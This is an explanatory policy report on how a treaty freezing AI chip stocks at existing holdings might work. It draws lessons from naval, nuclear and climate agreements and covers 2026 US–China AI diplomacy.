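Japan kept the *Mutsu*, which was on the borderline between finished and unfinished, and scrapped an older battleship, the *Settsu*, instead. To restore the balance, the treaty allowed the United States to finish two more battleships, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and Britain to build two new ones. Both countries had to scrap older ships when these were ready. All three countries' ceilings rose by 5 per cent.

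A dispute over Colossus 2 or Stargate UAE could have the same result. If one party won an exception for a nearly finished data centre, its rivals would ask for exceptions of similar size, and the total would rise.

France's position in 1921 resembled Europe's today. France had built few capital ships during the First World War and asked for 350,000 tons to catch up. It got 175,000, the same as Italy, because the limits were based on existing strength and did not account for why France had fallen behind.

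The comparison with the naval treaty fails on time and scale. That treaty assumed that a capital ship would serve for 20 years, and the signatories abandoned most new construction for ten, so a count of the fleets stayed roughly correct for a long time. A count of AI chips would be out of date within months. There were also few enough ships for the treaty to name those to be scrapped, as If Anyone Builds It notes, whereas chip inspectors would need millions of serial numbers. Japan started from 60 per cent of the American limit, a far larger share than China would get from a freeze.

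R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank that favours free markets, concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing but sign nothing. It cites Japan, which gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty and then built without limits, while the other navies had spent years planning around the old rules. The commentary also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That is a fair objection to a treaty that measured models or research, but H100-equivalents would serve much the same purpose for chips, with all the weaknesses of a measure based on rated speed.

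### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's past date

Article IX of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, too late for any other government to qualify by testing a bomb.

The nuclear treaty's cut-off date was already past, which discouraged a rush to qualify but gave countries that had missed it a reason to stay out. India, which first tested a device in 1974, has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. A chip treaty with an early date could keep Saudi Arabia or India out for the same reason. However, the nuclear date only sorted states into two groups. It did not set the size of their arsenals, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two decades. Nuclear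 tests are also public events, so there is little doubt about when they happened, while the date of a server delivery is harder to establish.

### Kyoto's 1990 baseline

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries in 2008–2012 to a percentage of their emissions in a base year, normally 1990. Russia and Ukraine had to stay at 100 per cent. This was an easy target, because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. If a country's emissions were a third below the 1990 level throughout the five years, it had this much left over:

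5 years × 1/3 = about 1.7 years' worth of its 1990 emissions

Russia's emissions were roughly that far below the baseline, and Ukraine's were down by more than half. Critics called the surplus "hot air". The protocol allowed countries to sell it, and Ukraine sold some to Japan.

China could ask for something similar, based on the 40 per cent share that Pilz and colleagues tentatively found for early 2022. Forty per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 8 million, several times what China holds even counting smuggled and rented chips. China could keep the difference for later growth or, if the treaty allowed trading, sell it to American companies that needed it.

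Kyoto's negotiators also used some of the defences discussed above. Article 3 let former communist countries choose a different base year or period, and Hungary used its average for 1985–1987. In 2012, the Doha Amendment cancelled any part of a country's new allowance that exceeded its average emissions in 2008–2010. A chip treaty could similarly cancel entitlements that a state had not used for several years.

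After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, it could not enter into force without Russia, and a generous emissions target made it easier for Russia to join. A generous baseline might likewise be needed to get China to sign a chip treaty. But Russia and Ukraine had surplus emissions allowances because their emissions had fallen, while almost every large owner's chip stock is rising. An old chip baseline would create spare entitlement only if the treaty applied the old percentage shares to a new total. If it used the old quantities, even China's entitlement would be far too small to cover its chips.

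## Whether the largest holders would gain or lose

The largest holders would gain from a freeze compared with a treaty that allocated chips by some other rule, such as GDP. The United States produces about 26 per cent of the world's GDP at market exchange rates, and China about 17 per cent. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, quotas in proportion to GDP would give the United States 5.2 million and China 3.4 million. A freeze by ownership would give the United States at least 15.7 million and China about 1.3 million.

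It is much less clear that the largest holders would do better with a treaty than without one. Their chips would probably earn more, but the holders would give up very fast growth. No published study appears to model the grandfathering of AI chips, so any answer has to rely on simple arithmetic and evidence from other markets.

### Why existing chips would earn more

If the stock of chips is fixed and demand keeps growing, users bid against each other until those who value computing power least drop out. The rental price rises, but the chips cost no more to run, so the owner keeps the whole increase, which economists call a scarcity rent.

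Suppose a cloud company owns one million H100-equivalents, rents them out all year at $2 an hour each, and spends $0.50 an hour on electricity and staff. A freeze then pushes the rental price up by half, to $3:

- Before: 1 million × 8,760 hours × ($2.00 − $0.50) = $13.1 billion a year
- After: 1 million × 8,760 hours × ($3.00 − $0.50) = $21.9 billion a year

The price rises by 50 per cent and the company's earnings, before the cost of the chips, by 67 per cent.

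Some owners would not get this money until their contracts ended. For example, if CoreWeave's deal with Meta fixes the price, Meta would benefit from cheap chips until the end of 2031.

A lasting quota would also protect incumbents from newcomers. xAI went from owning almost no chips to about 550,000 H100-equivalents in sixteen months. Under the quota, a company trying to do the same would have to buy its entitlement from companies it wanted to compete with, and they could refuse to sell.

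Part of the owners' gain would come at the expense of chip makers. If owners replaced a fixed stock of 20 million units every five years, they would buy 4 million a year, compared with the 13.3 million they added in 2025. Nvidia would lose most of its sales and might have to cut prices to win replacement orders.

### What free carbon allowances did for European companies

The EU's emissions trading system, which started in 2005, limits carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry. A company must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. In the early years, governments gave companies nearly all the allowances free, largely based on their past emissions.

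Power companies received the allowances for free but still charged customers for them. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. At an allowance price of €20 per tonne, generating a megawatt-hour used allowances that the company could have sold for €18, so it wanted €18 more for that electricity.

*CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) compared electricity prices in Germany and the Netherlands with fuel and allowance prices, and also modelled both markets. It estimated that power companies passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the allowances' value, which in the coal example is a windfall of €10.80 to €18 per megawatt-hour. *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (Fabra and Reguant, 2014) used detailed bid data from the Spanish electricity market and found that a €1 rise in emissions costs raised the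 electricity price by about 80 cents on average.

In late April 2006, the price of an allowance fell by about half within days. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chyong and Mansur, 2013) examined the returns of 552 European stocks and found that shares in carbon-intensive and electricity-intensive industries fell. Cheaper allowances should have raised these share prices if the system was a burden on the companies. Investors apparently expected the companies to lose more from lower product prices than they saved on allowances.

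Heavy industry also profited. The consultancy CE Delft estimated in 2016 that energy-intensive companies in 19 European countries had made about €24 billion from the system between 2008 and 2014. The estimate is less certain than the electricity results because it depends on assumptions about how much of the allowances' value each industry passed on to customers.

Owners of grandfathered chips could profit in the same way. A cloud company that got its entitlement free would still charge the market price for computing. Governments could collect that profit instead by auctioning the entitlements, as the EU has done with emission allowances for most power companies since 2013.

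The size of the windfall may be quite different for chips. Households and factories can't easily cut their electricity use from one hour to the next, while many AI customers could switch to a smaller model. The European power companies were also in a slow-growing business, so a carbon cap did not require them to give up growth like that of the world's chip owners, whose total capacity tripled in 2025.

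### The growth they would give up

The comparison with continued growth depends mainly on how rental prices change. The table covers the company with one million H100-equivalents and also subtracts the cost of the hardware. That cost is $0.73 an hour over five years, based on Oracle's estimated cost on Batam of $32,000 per unit, including the building. Running the chip adds $0.50 an hour, for a total of $1.23.

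| Case | Units | Rental price per hour | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 million | $2.00 | $6.7 billion |
| Freeze, price up by half | 1 million | $3.00 | $15.5 billion |
| Growth, price unchanged | 3 million | $2.00 | $20.2 billion |
| Growth, price down by a quarter | 3 million | $1.50 | $7.1 billion |

The company does better by tripling its fleet than under a freeze unless the rental price falls by more than 9 per cent, to below $1.82. A freeze would, however, save it the $64 billion that two million more units cost.

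Rents for GPUs rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, even though the number of GPUs was growing quickly. If demand stays that strong, the largest holders would lose more from being unable to expand than they would gain from a freeze. If the AI boom ended in a glut, they might have been better off with a freeze.

Investors are counting on growth. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that could not add computing power would have to give up on most of that market or serve it with far more efficient models.

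The United States would also give up further growth in its lead in computing power. If companies worldwide add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 79 per cent going to American owners and 1 million units to China, the American lead will rise from about 12 to 1 to about 18 to 1. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold lead in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, the rise in the American lead would add only two to four months.

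Export policy could matter more than a treaty. The article cites projections by the Institute for Progress in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell freely to China, the advantage could shrink to about 2 to 1. An American government that expected to lose the domestic argument over export controls might therefore find a treaty that froze its lead at 12 to 1 attractive.

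The R Street Institute warns that if the United States limits its AI companies, other countries can catch up with or overtake it. This is a strong argument against a limit that only the United States observes. But if every country observed the freeze, China would stay at 1.3 million units and could not catch up in chips.

Cheating is the harder problem for the leader. The R Street Institute points to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building a huge weapons programme. Hiding the same number of chips would help the smaller party much more. One million hidden H100-equivalents would increase China's stock by 77 per cent and the American stock by 6 per cent. If only China hid them, the American lead would fall from 12:1 to about 7:1.

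### What the owners may do with their chips

A freeze without limits on how chips are used would suit the largest holders best. Google could move chips from search or cloud customers to DeepMind and train a model that nobody with a small stock could match.

A ban on large training runs would remove most of this advantage. MIRI's draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, which is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned both runs.

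Sixteen H100s would take two years to complete the largest permitted training run, while a thousand would take 12 days. China has enough computing power for more than a thousand groups of that larger size. The American lead of 12 to 1 would therefore barely affect who could train the best new model, although it would still determine who could serve more customers.

That helps explain why Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their agreement, even though it lets American owners keep every chip. The lead would last at first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on selling their existing models and nobody else could legally train a rival on the same scale. But software gets more efficient, and if it improved threefold each year, a permitted training run after three years would match one that uses 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. The draft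 also restricts research into better algorithms, and rivals would catch up more slowly if governments could enforce that restriction.

A training ban would hold rents down at first, too. Suppose the five leading developers were using a third of their 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for training and research that the treaty prohibited. The ban would free 2 million units, a tenth of the world's stock, and their owners would have to find other customers. Chips also age, so if owners had no right to replace them, chips might soon become scarce, but the owners would have less and less to rent out.

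Chip holders with many existing customers and no ambition to build a better model would gain most from such a treaty. Oracle and CoreWeave fit that description fairly well, unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What China would gain and lose

China's share of the world's AI chips probably fell by more than half in 2024 and 2025. A freeze would stop the fall, but China would give up the right to use the chips its own factories could make later. If Huawei kept producing 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, four years of output would add 3.5 million, almost three times the stock China had at the end of 2025.

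A freeze helps China if Beijing wants chips mainly to compete for the most powerful model, because its share of chips matters most in that race. But if Beijing wants them to run robots, factories and public services, it needs a large absolute number, and a freeze hurts even if the United States gives up much more.

According to the Astral Codex Ten article, China's strategy is to be a "fast follower". It expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then it accepts models one or two years behind the American ones and tries to win by putting them to use faster, for example in drones and manufacturing. If that is right, a short freeze would do China little harm, but a permanent one would start to hold it back just as its factories were ready.

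American opponents would also worry about chip factories. If the treaty limited chip stocks but not manufacturing, China would have years to improve its production and could then withdraw, much better able to expand than before. MIRI's draft would track new chips, but tracking does not prevent a country from learning to make better ones.

### Does the American lead make a deal more likely?

Supporters of export controls see the US lead in chips as leverage. They argue that a government will accept a mutual limit if it expects to lose a race without one. If Washington allowed chip sales to China first, Beijing would have less reason to sign. They conclude that the United States should ease its controls only as part of a deal.

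Critics answer that a deal also needs trust, and that the controls have damaged it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American policy for blocking an international safety regime, which could not work globally without China. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

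*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut.

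This result counts against relying on export controls alone. It is less relevant to a verified freeze, because inspectors would notice if the laggard started to build up its stock.

Both sides assume that Beijing takes the race seriously. The Astral Codex Ten article claims that China's leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence. If so, Washington has little leverage from threatening to build it first, and Beijing has little reason to stop out of fear of a catastrophe. The American lead would become useful in negotiations only if Chinese leaders changed their minds about what advanced AI could do.

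### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for slower progress, but not for a freeze on chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreements with China, the most ambitious of which would be a full pause.

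He also wanted tighter chip controls on China. The New Indian Express objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions. A limit on chip stocks would be easier to check in this respect.

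Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he considers a halt hard to achieve and undesirable. He proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

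Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay. The American and Chinese governments did not support it. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times said the proposal was meant to hold back China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

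Many American critics accused Amodei of self-interest. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) also supports regulation but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the economic argument that established companies can afford to comply with strict rules but new ones can't.

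The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls such theories clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had those companies.

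That is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are invented, but not to The American Conservative's economic argument, because a rule can protect incumbents even if they propose it for honest reasons. For example, European governments wanted the carbon market to cut emissions, but power companies still made windfall profits from it.

The accusation fits licences and audits better than a limit on chips. Under an owner's quota based on holdings at the end of 2025, Google and Amazon would collect the rent from Anthropic.

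Others think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and argues that by racing, the company encourages others to race. Investors did not seem alarmed by the second essay. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, but a plan that seriously threatened the company's growth probably would not have produced that rise. A freeze on the company's computing power would be much harsher than a two-week wait.

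### The US–China talks up to December 2026

The talks on AI risks that the two governments agreed to in September do not cover limits on chips. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

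Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing American aims on 10 November, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said in an interview that the main result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).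 He also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that, on the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that could "control or restrain" AI and would not allow it. That position rules out a stockpile limit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts it with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi did not publicly propose a limit on chips either.

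The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
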